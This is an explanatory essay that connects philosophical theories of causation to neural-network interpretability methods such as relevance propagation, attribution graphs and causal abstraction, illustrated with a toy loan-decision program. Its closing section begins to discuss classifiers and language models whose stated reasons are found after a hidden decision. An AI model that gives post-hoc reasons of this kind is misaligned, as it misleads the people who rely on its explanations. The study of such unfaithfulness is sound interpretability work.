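The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* names two forerunners of the modern theories, Jerrold Aronson in 1971 and David Fair in 1979, who appealed to energy and momentum. Later philosophers wanted a general way to tell real causal processes from apparent ones. When a rotating lamp sweeps a spot of light along a wall, each patch of light comes from the lamp, not from the patch before it, even though the spot looks like a moving object. If the wall is far enough away, the spot can travel faster than light, which no causal process can do.

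In 1984 Wesley Salmon proposed that a process is causal if it can transmit a mark, meaning a local change in its structure. A moving car is a causal process because a scratch on it travels with it. If someone holds a red filter at one point in a beam that casts a moving spot of light on a wall, the spot turns red there and then goes back to white, so the moving spot is not a causal process.

This test counts some shadows as causal processes. Early in the morning, the leading edge of the Sydney Opera House's shadow is closer to the Harbour Bridge than to the Opera House. Later it becomes closer to the Opera House and stays that way, so it seems to have acquired a mark and carried it. The test also excludes some real causal processes, because it requires them to carry the mark without further interactions, and a sound wave cannot exist without interacting with the air. Kistler (2025), in *Metaphysics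 of Causation*, describes the account as circular, because it defines a mark as a change that a causal interaction introduces and a causal interaction as one that introduces a mark. Whether a process could carry a mark also seems to depend on what would happen if someone made one. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, argues that Salmon's account collapses into a counterfactual theory.

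Phil Dowe replaced marks with conserved quantities, such as mass-energy, momentum and electric charge, which physical laws neither create nor destroy. His version has two parts:

- A causal process is the path through space and time of an object that possesses a conserved quantity.
- A causal interaction is an intersection of such paths that involves an exchange of a conserved quantity.

Salmon then gave up marks too, which *Causality and Conserved Quantities* (Dowe, 1995) identifies as the main change in Salmon's revised theory. But Salmon required an object to transmit a quantity, not just possess it. In his final version, an object transmits a quantity between two points if it holds a fixed amount of it at every stage between them, without any interaction that exchanges that quantity. A shadow has a shape and a speed but no energy or momentum, so it doesn't count as a causal process whether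 the theory requires possession or transmission.

Neither definition identifies which features of a process matter. If a player chalks the white ball and it then knocks the black ball into a pocket, an unbroken series of processes and interactions leads from the chalking to the sinking, yet the chalking didn't cause the sinking. Dowe responded by requiring the series to link the particular quantities involved. If a rolling steel ball picks up an electric charge and later hits another ball, no interaction links its charge to its momentum, so the charging is not a cause of the collision. The chalk mark is harder to deal with, because someone would first have to describe it in terms of conserved quantities.

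### Production without dependence

Hall, in *Two Concepts of Causation*, argues that "cause" covers two different relations. Dependence is the familiar counterfactual one. Production is the relation we have in mind when we say that one event brought another about. Hall links production to three principles:

- Transitivity: whatever produces a producer of an event also produces the event.
- Locality: a continuous series of intermediate events connects a cause to its effect.
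- Intrinsicness: the causal structure of a process depends only on the character of the process itself and the laws of nature.

Production and dependence usually go together, but each can occur without the other. Ana's refusal is a case of production without dependence. Hall discusses a case of dependence without production, in which heavy rain in April keeps a forest from burning in May, and lightning sets it alight in June. Without the rain there would have been no trees left to burn, so the June fire depends on the rain, but the rain did nothing to produce it.

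Someone who asks how a decision actually came about seems to be asking about production. By the intrinsicness principle, an unused backup cannot change what the main process did. Hall uses this principle to extend simple tests to difficult cases. He finds a similar process with no backup, uses dependence to identify the causes there, and applies the result wherever the same process recurs.

The method works well on the lender. When an applicant has only missed payments, the two-check lender gives M = 1 and R = 1 and refuses the loan. The refusal depends on the missed payments. Ana's run contains the same sequence, so her missed payments produced her refusal too. For Ben, who has only a short file, the sequence is F = 1, B = 1 and refusal. Ana's run doesn't contain that sequence, because her B is 0. In the twin, her run matches the sequence for a short file and not the one for missed payments.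 With parallel checks, her run matches both sequences, so each problem produced the refusal, the description that the Halpern–Pearl definition doesn't allow.

Hall warns that real processes will rarely match perfectly, so the method needs a looser standard of similarity. This problem doesn't arise in a small program, because a 1 in one run is identical to a 1 in another. In a neural network, the activations on two different inputs are almost never identical, so a researcher would have to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

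Transference theories are attempts to explain what production consists of. In Kistler's example from the brain, cells called microglia clear away debris before astrocytes, another type of cell, can do so. The microglia seem to be the cause because they pass energy and momentum to the debris. But physical transmission happens almost everywhere, so the astrocytes probably pass something to the debris as well. Kistler answers this general worry by choosing the relevant process according to which property of the effect needs explaining.

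The worry is serious for computers because a processor uses electricity to work out that B = 0 just as it does to work out that R = 1, and both results reach the final sum as electrical signals. An auditor who looks only at energy has no reason to favour one check over the other. The signals differ in the values they stand for, so a transference theory of computation needs a quantity at the level of the program rather than the hardware.

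### What a computation could pass on

One might expect that quantity to be information, and a statistic called transfer entropy appears to measure its flow. It is the amount by which the past of X reduces uncertainty about the next value of Y, beyond what Y's own past already tells us:

transfer entropy from X to Y = H(next Y | past Y) − H(next Y | past Y and past X)

H is uncertainty in bits. But X can help to predict Y without affecting it, as with the "late payer" label on the clerk's screen, which no part of the program reads. For the same population as before, uncertainty about the decision is 0.97 bits, and seeing the label reduces this to 0.80 bits on average. One applicant's result doesn't help to predict the next one's, so the transfer entropy is the difference, 0.17 bits, although nothing passed from the label to the decision. The measure also averages over many applicants, so it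 can't describe Ana's run.

Mueller considered conserved quantities as a possible alternative to the counterfactual theory. He suggested that in recurrent networks and state space models, the quantity might be related to the state vector, a list of numbers. These networks read an input one piece at a time and carry the vector from each step to the next. Causal analysis would then involve finding which components write to the state and which erase from it.

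Suppose such a network reads Ana's payment history month by month. In March it reads a missed payment and changes one entry in the state from 0 to 1. If nothing alters the entry, it is still 1 in December, when the network makes its decision. This is close to Salmon's idea that a process holds a fixed amount of a quantity at every stage between interactions. But nothing else in the network lost 1 when that entry gained it, so the quantity is not conserved in the physicist's sense. For Kistler, transmission presupposes conservation, and by that standard the network stores a value but doesn't transmit one.

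Mueller left open what the quantity could be in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The obvious candidate is the residual stream, the running total of the layers' outputs. Whatever a component adds remains part of the total, although a later component can cancel it by adding the opposite. Apart from a final rescaling, the score for each possible next word is a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, so a researcher can divide the score exactly among the starting value and the components that added to it. For example, a word has 3 points if the starting value gives it 1, one component adds 4 and another subtracts 2.

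But a billiard ball loses the momentum it gives away, whereas a component that reads a value from the stream leaves it intact for others to read. This is closer to copying than to transfer. The division also goes back only one step from the answer. It shows which component added 4 points but not why, because that component did more than add when it calculated its output from the stream. Going further back requires a rule for dividing each component's output among its inputs.

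### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation supplies such rules. As Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, describe it, the method starts with a quantity at the output, such as the score of the chosen answer, and passes it backwards one layer at a time. Each unit shares its relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its activation. In the simplest version, if unit i has activation aᵢ and feeds unit j through a connection of weight wᵢⱼ, its relevance r is

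rᵢ = Σⱼ (aᵢwᵢⱼ ÷ Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ) × rⱼ

The fraction is i's share of everything that went into j. The shares for each j add up to 1, so the total does not change between layers:

Σᵢ rᵢ = Σⱼ rⱼ

This is the conservation rule. It prevents relevance from disappearing or appearing from nowhere on the way back to the input.

In Ana's case, the final sum is R + B = 1 + 0. If the refusal starts with a relevance of 1, the shares are:

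relevance of R = 1 ÷ (1 + 0) × 1 = 1

relevance of B = 0 ÷ (1 + 0) × 1 = 0

R comes entirely from M, so her missed payments receive all the credit, and her short file receives none because B has no relevance to pass back. For the twin, the short file receives 1 and the missed payments 0. These verdicts are right, and the auditor reached them without asking what would have happened in any other run. With parallel checks, each problem receives ½. The method requires access to the program's interior, as Shapley values did.

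### How attribution graphs are built

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, apply similar accounting to language models. Working at the AI company Anthropic, they represent the model's computation on one prompt as an attribution graph, whose arrows carry numerical contributions. They build it as follows:

1. They train a substitute for the model's MLPs, the blocks that process each position in the text separately. The substitute consists of features, units that often respond to something a person can name, such as the word "digital". Only a small proportion are active at once.
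2. They run the original model on the prompt and compare each MLP's output with the substitute's reconstruction. The difference becomes an error term, which they add back.
3. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much the model draws on each earlier word, and the scaling factors that keep activations at a standard size.

After this, the direct effects between features are linear. If an active feature s has activation aₛ and the weight of its connection to feature t is w, then

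contribution of s to t = aₛ × w

The input to a feature t is the sum of the contributions from earlier features, and t becomes active if the sum passes a threshold. If three earlier features contribute 4, 3 and −2, the input is 5. A researcher can start at the answer and follow the largest contributions back to the prompt.

In one example, an 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Features for each word promoted features for writing its initial in the right position, which promoted "DAG". The researchers then reversed the sign of some features in the original model. Reversing the features for "Digital" or "Analytics" weakened a later group of features that promotes words starting with "DA", as expected from the graph.

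The error terms, which represent whatever the features failed to reconstruct, have no incoming arrows, so a path traced back to one ends there. Without error terms, the best substitute for the 18-layer model chose the same next word as the original on only half of the test prompts, although these excluded easy cases. Adding the errors makes the outputs match exactly, but it doesn't explain the part of the calculation that the error terms stand for.

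Because attention is frozen, the graph also leaves out why the model moved information from one word to another, though it includes the information itself. "National" has little influence in the graph of the acronym, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where the model directs its attention. They also remove minor features to make graphs readable, which typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and loses about 20% of the behaviour the graphs explain.

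Ameisen and colleagues accept that the substitute, like the lender's twin, may produce the same outputs as the original through different mechanisms. They check for this with interventions, and report that the results generally agree with the graphs in direction, with some deviations. So the evidence that these graphs describe production comes from tests of dependence. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) describes the graphs as "(partially)" revealing the steps a model took, which is a fair qualification.

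### Relevance compared with patching

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared relevance directly with activation patching. Attribution patching relies on the output's slopes, which can be very noisy in large networks. Relevance patching, or RelP, replaces the slope with a coefficient ρ from relevance propagation, where a unit's relevance is its activation times ρ:

estimated effect = (replacement activation − original activation) × ρ

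Both approximations need only two runs of the model and one backward calculation, however many components the researcher tests. The comparison used eight models, ranging from 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and 100 pairs of prompts for the name-completion task, with the names swapped in the second prompt of each pair. Across the models, RelP matched activation patching more closely than attribution patching did. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, RelP's results had a correlation of 0.956 with those of activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

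That difference is large, but it is the paper's showcase figure, and the gains were largest for MLP outputs and the residual stream. On a grammar task in a small model, RelP found circuits about as faithful as those from integrated gradients, a slower method that averages slopes over many intermediate inputs. Better approximations would be useful. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how language models make mistakes with brackets, tried approximations such as edge attribution patching, but the resulting circuits were not very faithful. The researchers went back to activation patching and tested only attention heads to limit the computation.

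But activation patching measures dependence, so agreement with it is a strange standard for a theory of production. Patching Ana's R to 0 everywhere had no effect on the total, because the backup took over. If RelP treats the backup's gate, 1 − R, as a constant, as relevance rules often do with gates, then R has a coefficient of 1 and the predicted effect is (0 − 1) × 1 = −1. Attribution patching correctly predicts no effect, because lowering R slightly would raise B by the same amount, so the slope is 0.

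The method that correctly identifies what produced Ana's refusal is therefore the one that mispredicts the effect of the patch. A tracer that always agreed with patching would miss main components whenever a backup took over. The correlation of 0.956 is good evidence that relevance can predict the effects of many interventions with little compute, but not that it identifies the components that produced a decision when patching them wouldn't change it. Testing that would require networks in which researchers already know which component is the backup.

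### A fact about the network or a bookkeeping rule

The prediction for Ana's patch depended on how the tracer treated the gate. Relevance was easy to divide at the final sum because the program adds R and B, but B is a product, F × (1 − R), and a product has no obvious way to be divided between its factors. For Ben, both factors are 1 and the result is 1. Because either factor alone could reduce the result to 0, each could be given full credit, but the credit would then total 2. The half-rule, one of the rules that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues list for transformers, prevents this doubling by giving each factor half the credit.

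For Ana the product is 0, but a tracer that calculates relevance with coefficients, as RelP does, can still split this zero into a positive and a negative amount that cancel. The table shows the result for three treatments of the gate, counting the 1 in "1 − R" as an input that can receive credit.

| Treatment of the gate in Ana's run | R | F | The number 1 in the gate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
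| Hold 1 − R constant | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Apply the half-rule | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Use the plain slope | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

All three conserve relevance, but they give the payment check all, half or none of the credit, because conservation limits only the total and not how it is divided. In the last row, all the credit for the refusal goes to a constant in the code.

The rules for transformers keep the total constant in a similar way. They hold fixed the attention weights, the scaling factor in each normalisation step and the non-linear part of each activation function. Researchers chose these treatments partly because the total relevance would otherwise shrink or grow. Experiments could have refuted conservation in physics, whereas here the designer imposes it as a condition on the relevance scores. The philosopher John Norton raised the same worry about Dowe's and Salmon's theories, warning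 that people who were free to choose the conserved quantity could construct one that makes any process count as causal.

Relevance is partly a matter of fact. R supplied 1 to Ana's total and B supplied 0, whichever rule the tracer uses, and the path patch from R to the decision confirms this. Similarly, a component's direct contribution to a word's score follows from the network's weights and activations. Where the network multiplies, gates or rescales, relevance depends on the tracer's choice of rule. A trustworthy trace would show which of its parts depend on such choices.

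### Absences and disconnection

When an applicant has neither problem, M, F, R and B are all 0, and the program grants the loan because no check flagged anything. The final sum is 0 + 0, so the shares in the relevance formula are 0 ÷ 0. In practice, a tracer adds a small number to the denominator, which gives every input a relevance of 0. No input then counts as having passed anything on to the decision, although the applicant would want to know about the clean payment record and the long credit file.

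Whether a fact counts as an absence can depend on how a programmer encodes it. Suppose someone rewrites the two-check lender with its results reversed, so that P = 1 − R is 1 when the applicant passes the payment check and Q = 1 − B is 1 when the backup has no objection. The program lends if P + Q = 2. Ana has P = 0 and Q = 1, so her total is 1 and the program refuses her as before. But all the relevance of the total now goes to the backup and none to the payment check, which led to her refusal, whereas a physicist's change of notation doesn't redistribute energy in this way.

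A tracer can correct this by measuring from a reference case. Ana's P is 1 lower than that of an applicant who passes both checks, and her Q is the same, so the payment check accounts for the whole difference. RelP also makes this kind of comparison, because it multiplies by the change between two prompts. The drawback is that the result is no longer about Ana's run alone.

Inhibition is also a problem for the view that a cause passes something on to the decision. Her payment check switched the backup off by keeping B at 0, which transfers nothing. An attribution graph of her case would probably leave B out, because the feature nodes in such graphs are active features. When one feature completely suppresses another, the suppressed feature and the arrow leading to it are both missing. Ameisen and colleagues remark that attribution methods in general handle inhibition poorly.

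The philosopher Jonathan Schaffer uses cases of this kind to argue that causes need not be physically connected to their effects. In causation by disconnection, a cause works by removing an obstacle. Kistler cites the operon theory of gene expression, in which a repressor molecule keeps a gene inactive until another molecule stops the repressor. The second molecule triggers the gene's expression by removing what prevented it, as the April rain did for the June fire. If such cases involve causation, causation can't be the transfer of a conserved quantity.

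Dowe denies that they involve genuine causation. He calls the relation quasi-causation and defines it by what genuine causes would have done. On his account, A prevented B if A occurred and B did not, and some event x meets two conditions:

1. A interacted causally with the process that x started.
2. If A had not occurred, x would have caused B.

Bumping a billiard table can prevent a ball from going into a pocket in this way. For an omission to quasi-cause an outcome, he requires that some process caused the outcome and that the omitted event would have prevented it. Taking care not to bump the table therefore quasi-causes the ball to go in.

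If we let values in a program stand in for physical quantities, the definition fits the lender well. Ana's missed payments prevented the backup from flagging her, because R interacted with the short file in the product F × (1 − R). If R had been 0, the short file would have made B equal 1. An applicant's clean record quasi-causes a loan, because the final step issues the loan and missed payments would have stopped it.

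The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two replies from Schaffer. First, Dowe's theory covers causation only in the actual world, so it cannot define what "would have caused" means in a situation that didn't occur. Second, Dowe grants that quasi-causation plays the same role as causation in explanation, decision-making and inference. Schaffer concludes that the relation that covers all these cases has the better claim to be called causation.

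The problem about unrealised situations is much weaker for a program, because an auditor can set R to 0 and run it. The argument about explanation is harder to answer. Suppose the bank lets a manager vet an applicant's file, which switches off the backup check. A vetted applicant with a short file and no missed payments gets a loan. Without the vetting, the program would have refused the loan. The vetting passed nothing to the decision, and Dowe may be right that it isn't a genuine cause. Hall would say that the loan depends on the vetting but that the vetting did not produce it. Either way, an explanation of why the bank agreed to lend has to mention the manager, but a trace of what each step passed to the next would leave the manager out.

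## Whether a decision has one real sequence of steps

A neural network that refused Ana would have no part labelled "payment check", only millions of multiplications and additions. The order of these operations is not in doubt. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on causal explanation describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems whose operations anyone can walk through one by one. But a list of multiplications would not help Ana or her bank. They need an explanation in larger steps, such as a payment check, and it isn't obvious what makes it true that a network took those steps.

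### When a simple account is true of a detailed system

Researchers who study networks by intervention usually answer this question with causal abstraction, a relation in which a simple step-by-step model responds to interventions as the detailed system does. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, connect it to the older question of what it takes for a physical system, such as a brain, to run a particular algorithm. Early proposals required only that the system's states could be matched with the algorithm's so that each change in one tracked a change in the other. Critics objected that, with enough freedom in the matching, almost anything would count as running almost any algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard therefore want the match to hold under interventions, so that the simple model correctly describes both what happened and what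 would have happened if the system had been changed.

The definition needs an alignment. This assigns each variable in the simple model a group of parts in the detailed system and a rule for translating their values. Groups can't overlap, and some parts may belong to none. In a network, for example, R might correspond to two neurons, with equal activations translated as 1 and unequal ones as 0. The simple model is a causal abstraction of the system if, for every intervention that the alignment can translate,

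translation of (system's run after the intervention) = simple model's run after the translated intervention

The separate groups locate a variable in the system, but as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, agreement of this kind doesn't do so by itself.

In practice, researchers mostly use interchange interventions, which are activation patches with a predicted result. They copy the values of the aligned neurons from a run on one input, the source, into a run on another, the base. The same swap in the simple model gives the answer the network should produce. The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. Suppose it adds the first two and then the third. For the base input of 1, 3 and 5, the first sum is 4. For the source input of 4, 5 and 6, it is 9. Putting that 9 into the base calculation gives 9 + 5 = 14. If copying the aligned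 neurons' values makes the network answer 14 too, this is evidence that those neurons hold the first sum.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of swaps on which the two agree. For a variable X aligned with a group of neurons V, and n possible inputs,

IIA = (1 ÷ n²) × Σ_b Σ_s [H(b, X ← X(s)) = N(b, V ← V(s))]

H(b, X ← X(s)) is the simple model's output on base b when X takes the value it has on source s. N(b, V ← V(s)) is the network's output after the corresponding swap. The square bracket equals 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise. A network can answer every ordinary question correctly and still have an IIA below 1.

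### The first tests on neural networks

Geiger, Lu and colleagues turned the theory into a method for neural networks in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), building on a swapping technique from the year before. They studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The sentences were made from templates and came with a tree-shaped procedure that finds the right answer by comparing words, then phrases, then whole sentences. A version of the language model BERT got about 88% right on a hard test, while an LSTM, an older type of network, got 46%. The researchers wanted to know whether BERT did better because it followed a procedure similar to the tree-shaped one.

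For each comparison in the tree, the researchers took 1,000 examples and made swaps between all ordered pairs, which came to a million swaps for each location they tried. They then looked for the largest set of examples within which every swap gave the predicted answer. For almost all the comparisons, BERT's set was substantial and much larger than the LSTM's. The best match for the comparison of the two sentences' object phrases was in BERT's fourth layer, at the position of an adjective in the first sentence.

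The researchers also trained probes, small models that try to read information from the activations. The probes found the object comparison at nearly every location, but swaps showed that only a few of those locations affected the answer in the right way. This is probably the study's most useful result for reconstructing a decision sequence, because it means that information can be present long before or after the network uses it. The evidence for the tree itself is weaker, because the tree fitted only some of the examples. The researchers also tested each comparison in a separate simple model, so they didn't establish that BERT made the comparisons in the tree's order.

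### The lender and its twin under intervention

Suppose an auditor's simple model is the two-check lender, but the bank runs the twin. The obvious alignment matches R with R and B with B. The table shows what happens to Ana in each program when the auditor intervenes.

| Experiment on Ana's run | Two-check lender | Twin |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | R = 1, B = 0: refused | R = 0, B = 1: refused |
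| Set R to 0 | R = 0, B = 1: refused | R = 0, B = 1: refused |
| Set R to 1 | R = 1, B = 0: refused | R = 1, B = 1: refused |
| Set B to 0 | R = 1, B = 0: refused | R = 1, B = 0: refused |
| Set B to 1 | R = 1, B = 1: refused | R = 0, B = 1: refused |
| Set R to 0, freeze B at its actual value | R = 0, B = 0: loan granted | R = 0, B = 1: refused |
| Set B to 0, freeze R at its actual value | R = 1, B = 0: refused | R = 0, B = 0: loan granted |

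If a single step is set to 0 or 1, both programs make the same decision about every applicant. With R at 0, they refuse exactly the people with short files. With B at 0, they refuse exactly the people with missed payments. With either check at 1, they refuse everyone. Their decisions can differ if one check is set and the other is frozen at its actual value, as in the Halpern–Pearl definition. With the payment check set to 0 and the file check frozen, the lender approves Ana and the twin still refuses her.

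The freezing matters because it brings a value from the program's own run into the test. If the auditor sets both R and B to numbers chosen in advance, the programs give the same output again, because each adds the two. So an auditor who looks only at outputs can miss the decision sequence, even when intervening on the steps. The auditor has to read the checks or use values that the program produced.

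Interchange interventions do the latter. R has the same value in both programs for every source except Ana, for whom it is 1 in the lender and 0 in the twin. If the auditor copies her R into the run of someone with a long credit file, the lender refuses the loan and the twin grants it. Two of the four possible bases have long files, so the programs' decisions differ in 2 of the 16 swaps. The IIA for R is therefore 14 ÷ 16 = 0.875, as is the IIA for B.

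A score of 0.875 could easily be taken as a sign of a good approximation, although the account is wrong about Ana. Realistic sampling would raise the score. If 20% of applicants have missed payments and half have short files, as before, only one in ten has both problems, and randomly drawn pairs agree 95% of the time for R and 92% for B. The score is lower if we count only the swaps that should change the decision, as Geiger, Lu and colleagues did in part of their analysis. For each check, four of the 16 swaps should change it, and the twin gets three of those four right.

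The score also depends on the alignment. Suppose the twin copies the payment record into memory before either check runs, and the auditor matches the lender's R with this copy instead of the result of the twin's payment check. Then all 16 swaps give the predicted decision, so an account in which the payment check runs first and settles Ana's case seems to fit the twin perfectly. Testing the lender's backup as well would expose the mistake, because no single value stored in the twin behaves as B does in the lender.

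### Many perfect accounts of one small network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* studies networks small enough that all, or nearly all, candidate accounts of their computation can be listed. The networks were trained on logical functions such as XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The paper searches for accounts in two directions. One search starts from circuits. It lists the parts of the network that give the right answers with everything else removed, then looks for logic gates that each unit might be computing. The other starts from algorithms. It takes a formula for the function and looks for groups of neurons that match its steps with an IIA of 1.

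One XOR network with two three-unit hidden layers contained 85 perfect circuits, which had an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 accounts in all. Searching with two candidate algorithms produced 159 perfect alignments, some for each algorithm. As the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of accounts rose from 38 to 910,000 when they started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the count, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

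These totals overstate the disagreement about what happened in any one run. A circuit passes if it is enough to produce the answers, and more than one circuit can be enough. For example, when the checks run in parallel, Ana's case has two sufficient circuits, both part of the same sequence.

Some interpretations also describe the same steps in different ways. The researchers list 24 for one circuit, and two of these disagree only about the last gate. One makes it "not A" and the other "B and not A", where A and B are the results of the two units before it. The two gates give different results only if A and B are both 0, which no input causes under either interpretation, so the two interpretations agree about every step of every run. Forcing both units to 0 might tell them apart, but the researchers searched for interpretations using activations from ordinary runs.

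That still leaves the 159 alignments, which did pass intervention tests, and their simplicity doesn't show which is correct. The researchers reasonably doubt that needing one more unit than its rival makes an account false.

### Alignments that do the network's work

The problem gets worse when an alignment can recombine activations as well as pick out neurons. A network may spread one variable over many neurons, so researchers often recombine the activations before swapping them. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) describes distributed alignment search, in which a computer learns a rotation of the activations and matches each variable with a few of the rotated coordinates. The tester rotates the activations, swaps those coordinates and rotates back.

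A more powerful map can supply a step that the system lacks. If the four-row lookup table's only internal value is a row number equal to 2M + F, an auditor can decode the number into M and F, replace M with another applicant's value and encode the result. An applicant with no problems is in row 0. Ana's M moves them to row 2, where the table returns "refused", just as the lender does when it receives Ana's R. The table and the lender agree on all 16 swaps. By this test the table contains a payment check, though it only looks up a row.

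Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove a general version of this. If the map can be any reversible function on each layer, then any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, as long as the swapped values come from real inputs and five conditions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Every layer keeps enough information to tell all the inputs apart.
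- Every layer has some state that leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network gives the right answers.

A layer's state identifies the input, so the map can compute what any step of the algorithm would have produced. It can then return a state that leads to the answer the algorithm predicts, because every output is reachable.

The theorem only proves that such a map exists. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained such maps, and succeeded even with networks that don't meet the last condition. They used the name-completion task on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on models with random weights, even though these models can't do the task.

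More flexible maps also removed evidence about when a step takes place. In a small network trained to compare the vectors within each of two pairs and then compare the results, rotations could find the first comparisons in the early layers but much less well in the third. Non-linear maps found them almost perfectly in all three layers. Someone using rotations would conclude that these comparisons happen early, but the non-linear results give no grounds for that conclusion.

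*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a brain-scanning study in which standard statistical methods appeared to show a dead salmon responding to human emotions. The paper recommends repeating every analysis on a randomised version of the network. An explanation that fits the randomised version equally well is weak evidence of what training produced. The test is easy to run, and the maps above would have failed it.

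### Rival circuits in language models

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* left open whether larger models have the same problem, and several papers from 2026 suggest that they do. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that a task can have several faithful circuits with few connections in common. The number of possible circuits grows so fast with a model's size that some very different ones are bound to add up to nearly the same result. These circuits give the same answer if the model scores that answer clearly above the alternatives.

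How much this matters depends on whether the competing circuits do different things. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) studied Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters and found that varying the inputs produced circuits that looked different but were functionally interchangeable. On that evidence, the search method picks one of many equivalent circuits, and which one it picks has little bearing on how the model works. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and found circuits that were not interchangeable. Both may be right, since they varied different things, but a bank could hardly rely on the finding that the circuits are interchangeable.

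*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of small groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained models. Alternative explanations were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. This is only partly reassuring, because people are especially likely to want an explanation when a decision was close.

An explainer can respond by making a weaker claim. He and colleagues distinguish the claim that some circuit of at most a given size is enough from the claim that no smaller one is. A single example proves the first claim. Proving the second requires ruling out every smaller circuit, and the total work is the sum of the work needed for each. It is therefore much easier to support "these steps were enough to produce the refusal" than "these were the steps", though researchers habitually write about "the circuit"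 for a task.

### Which answers keep the real sequence

One answer is to restrict the permitted alignments. Sutter and colleagues suggest linear maps when there is reason to think that the network encodes the relevant features linearly, and admit that they have no principled rule for other cases. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that even linear maps can imitate a variable by linking causally unrelated features. In one grammar task, maps more flexible than a rotation risked making the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. But rotations missed meaningful representations in tasks that needed more flexible maps.

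Restriction preserves the idea of a real sequence if the reason for it lies in the system. R is a good variable for the lender because the program stores it separately and later steps read it. The copied payment record is a bad match for the payment check in the twin because the check hasn't run yet. If researchers prefer linear maps only for convenience, they have chosen an account without showing that it is the true one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that restriction mainly helps when an account merely predicts the data. When several mechanisms are each sufficient, it recommends more targeted interventions. Freezing B was such an intervention in Ana's case.

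Another answer is to require the account to hold on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that had not appeared in training, the IIA was low, so the maps had partly memorised the names. Geiger, Harding and Icard also think that the question of which alignments to permit is best explored alongside generalisation and prediction. Testing on new inputs is a good way to catch an alignment that does computation credited to the network, and it is compatible with there being one real sequence. But it can't guarantee that only one account will pass, because the lender has only four kinds of input and the false account of the twin's payment check was right about all of them.

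It is also possible to accept several true accounts at different levels. Three accounts of the two-check lender are all causal abstractions of it:

- The program refuses anyone with either problem.
- The payment check gives R = M, and the program refuses anyone with R = 1 or a short file.
- The payment check gives R = M, the backup gives B = F × (1 − R), and the program refuses if R + B is at least 1.

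Each account adds detail to the one before, and the three never conflict. The bank could give Ana any of them without misdescribing her case. This kind of pluralism still allows for one real sequence, because all three accounts summarise the same run. It also preserves the difference from the twin, since only the first account is true of the twin if R means the result of the payment check.

Accounts at the same level are harder to reconcile. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that compares one pair of inputs, compares another pair, and outputs 1 if the two comparisons agree. A second model makes the first comparison, computes the answer from all four inputs and copies it to the output. Each model's values can be calculated from the other's, since the missing comparison is 1 if the first comparison and the answer match, and 0 otherwise. Yet the answer depends on the second comparison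 in the first model, while the second model has no such step. Someone who counts both as equally true, and denies that anything about the system favours either, has given up requiring an explanation to match the order of the system's steps.

The same is true of someone who asks only that an explanation help people predict and control the system. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* presents this as a respectable option and compares it to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This may well be the right attitude for an engineer who wants to change a model's behaviour. But on this view, Ana's bank would have no reason to prefer a letter about missed payments to one about her short file if both gave future applicants the same advice.

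## Reasons found before the decision and reasons found after it

An explanation can give real reasons but misstate whether they were found before or after the decision. "We found missed payments on your record and therefore refused your loan" implies that the bank found the missed payments before it decided. Suppose a loan officer dislikes Ana, decides to refuse her loan, and then searches her file for a reason to put in the letter. Ana did miss payments, but they didn't influence the officer's decision. AI researchers encountered this problem first in text classifiers and later in language models that write out their reasoning.

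### Highlighted words and hidden decisions

In 2016 Lei and colleagues designed a classifier that seemed to guarantee that the reasons came first. It has two parts. A selector reads the whole text and marks some of its words, and a predictor then classifies the text from the marked words alone:

decision = predictor(words that the selector marked)

Jacovi and Goldberg call this design select-predict. Researchers accepted the marked words as a faithful explanation because the predictor provably had no other input. A user who disagreed with a decision could point to words the selector had missed. A developer could tell whether the selector had marked the wrong words or the predictor had misjudged the right ones.

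But the selector reads everything, and its training usually rewards it when the final decision is correct. It may therefore learn to decide first and encode that decision in its marks. For example, it could mark words near the beginning of a positive review and near the end of a negative one, so that the predictor needs only the positions of the marks. To check for this, Jacovi and Goldberg trained another classifier to guess each model's decision from the pattern of marks, without the words. They tested the original design, a later version by Bastings and colleagues, and FRESH, which trains the selector and predictor separately. The table gives the percentage of correct guesses, with gaps for models that the researchers could not train successfully.

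| Texts | Random guessing | Lei and colleagues | Bastings and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
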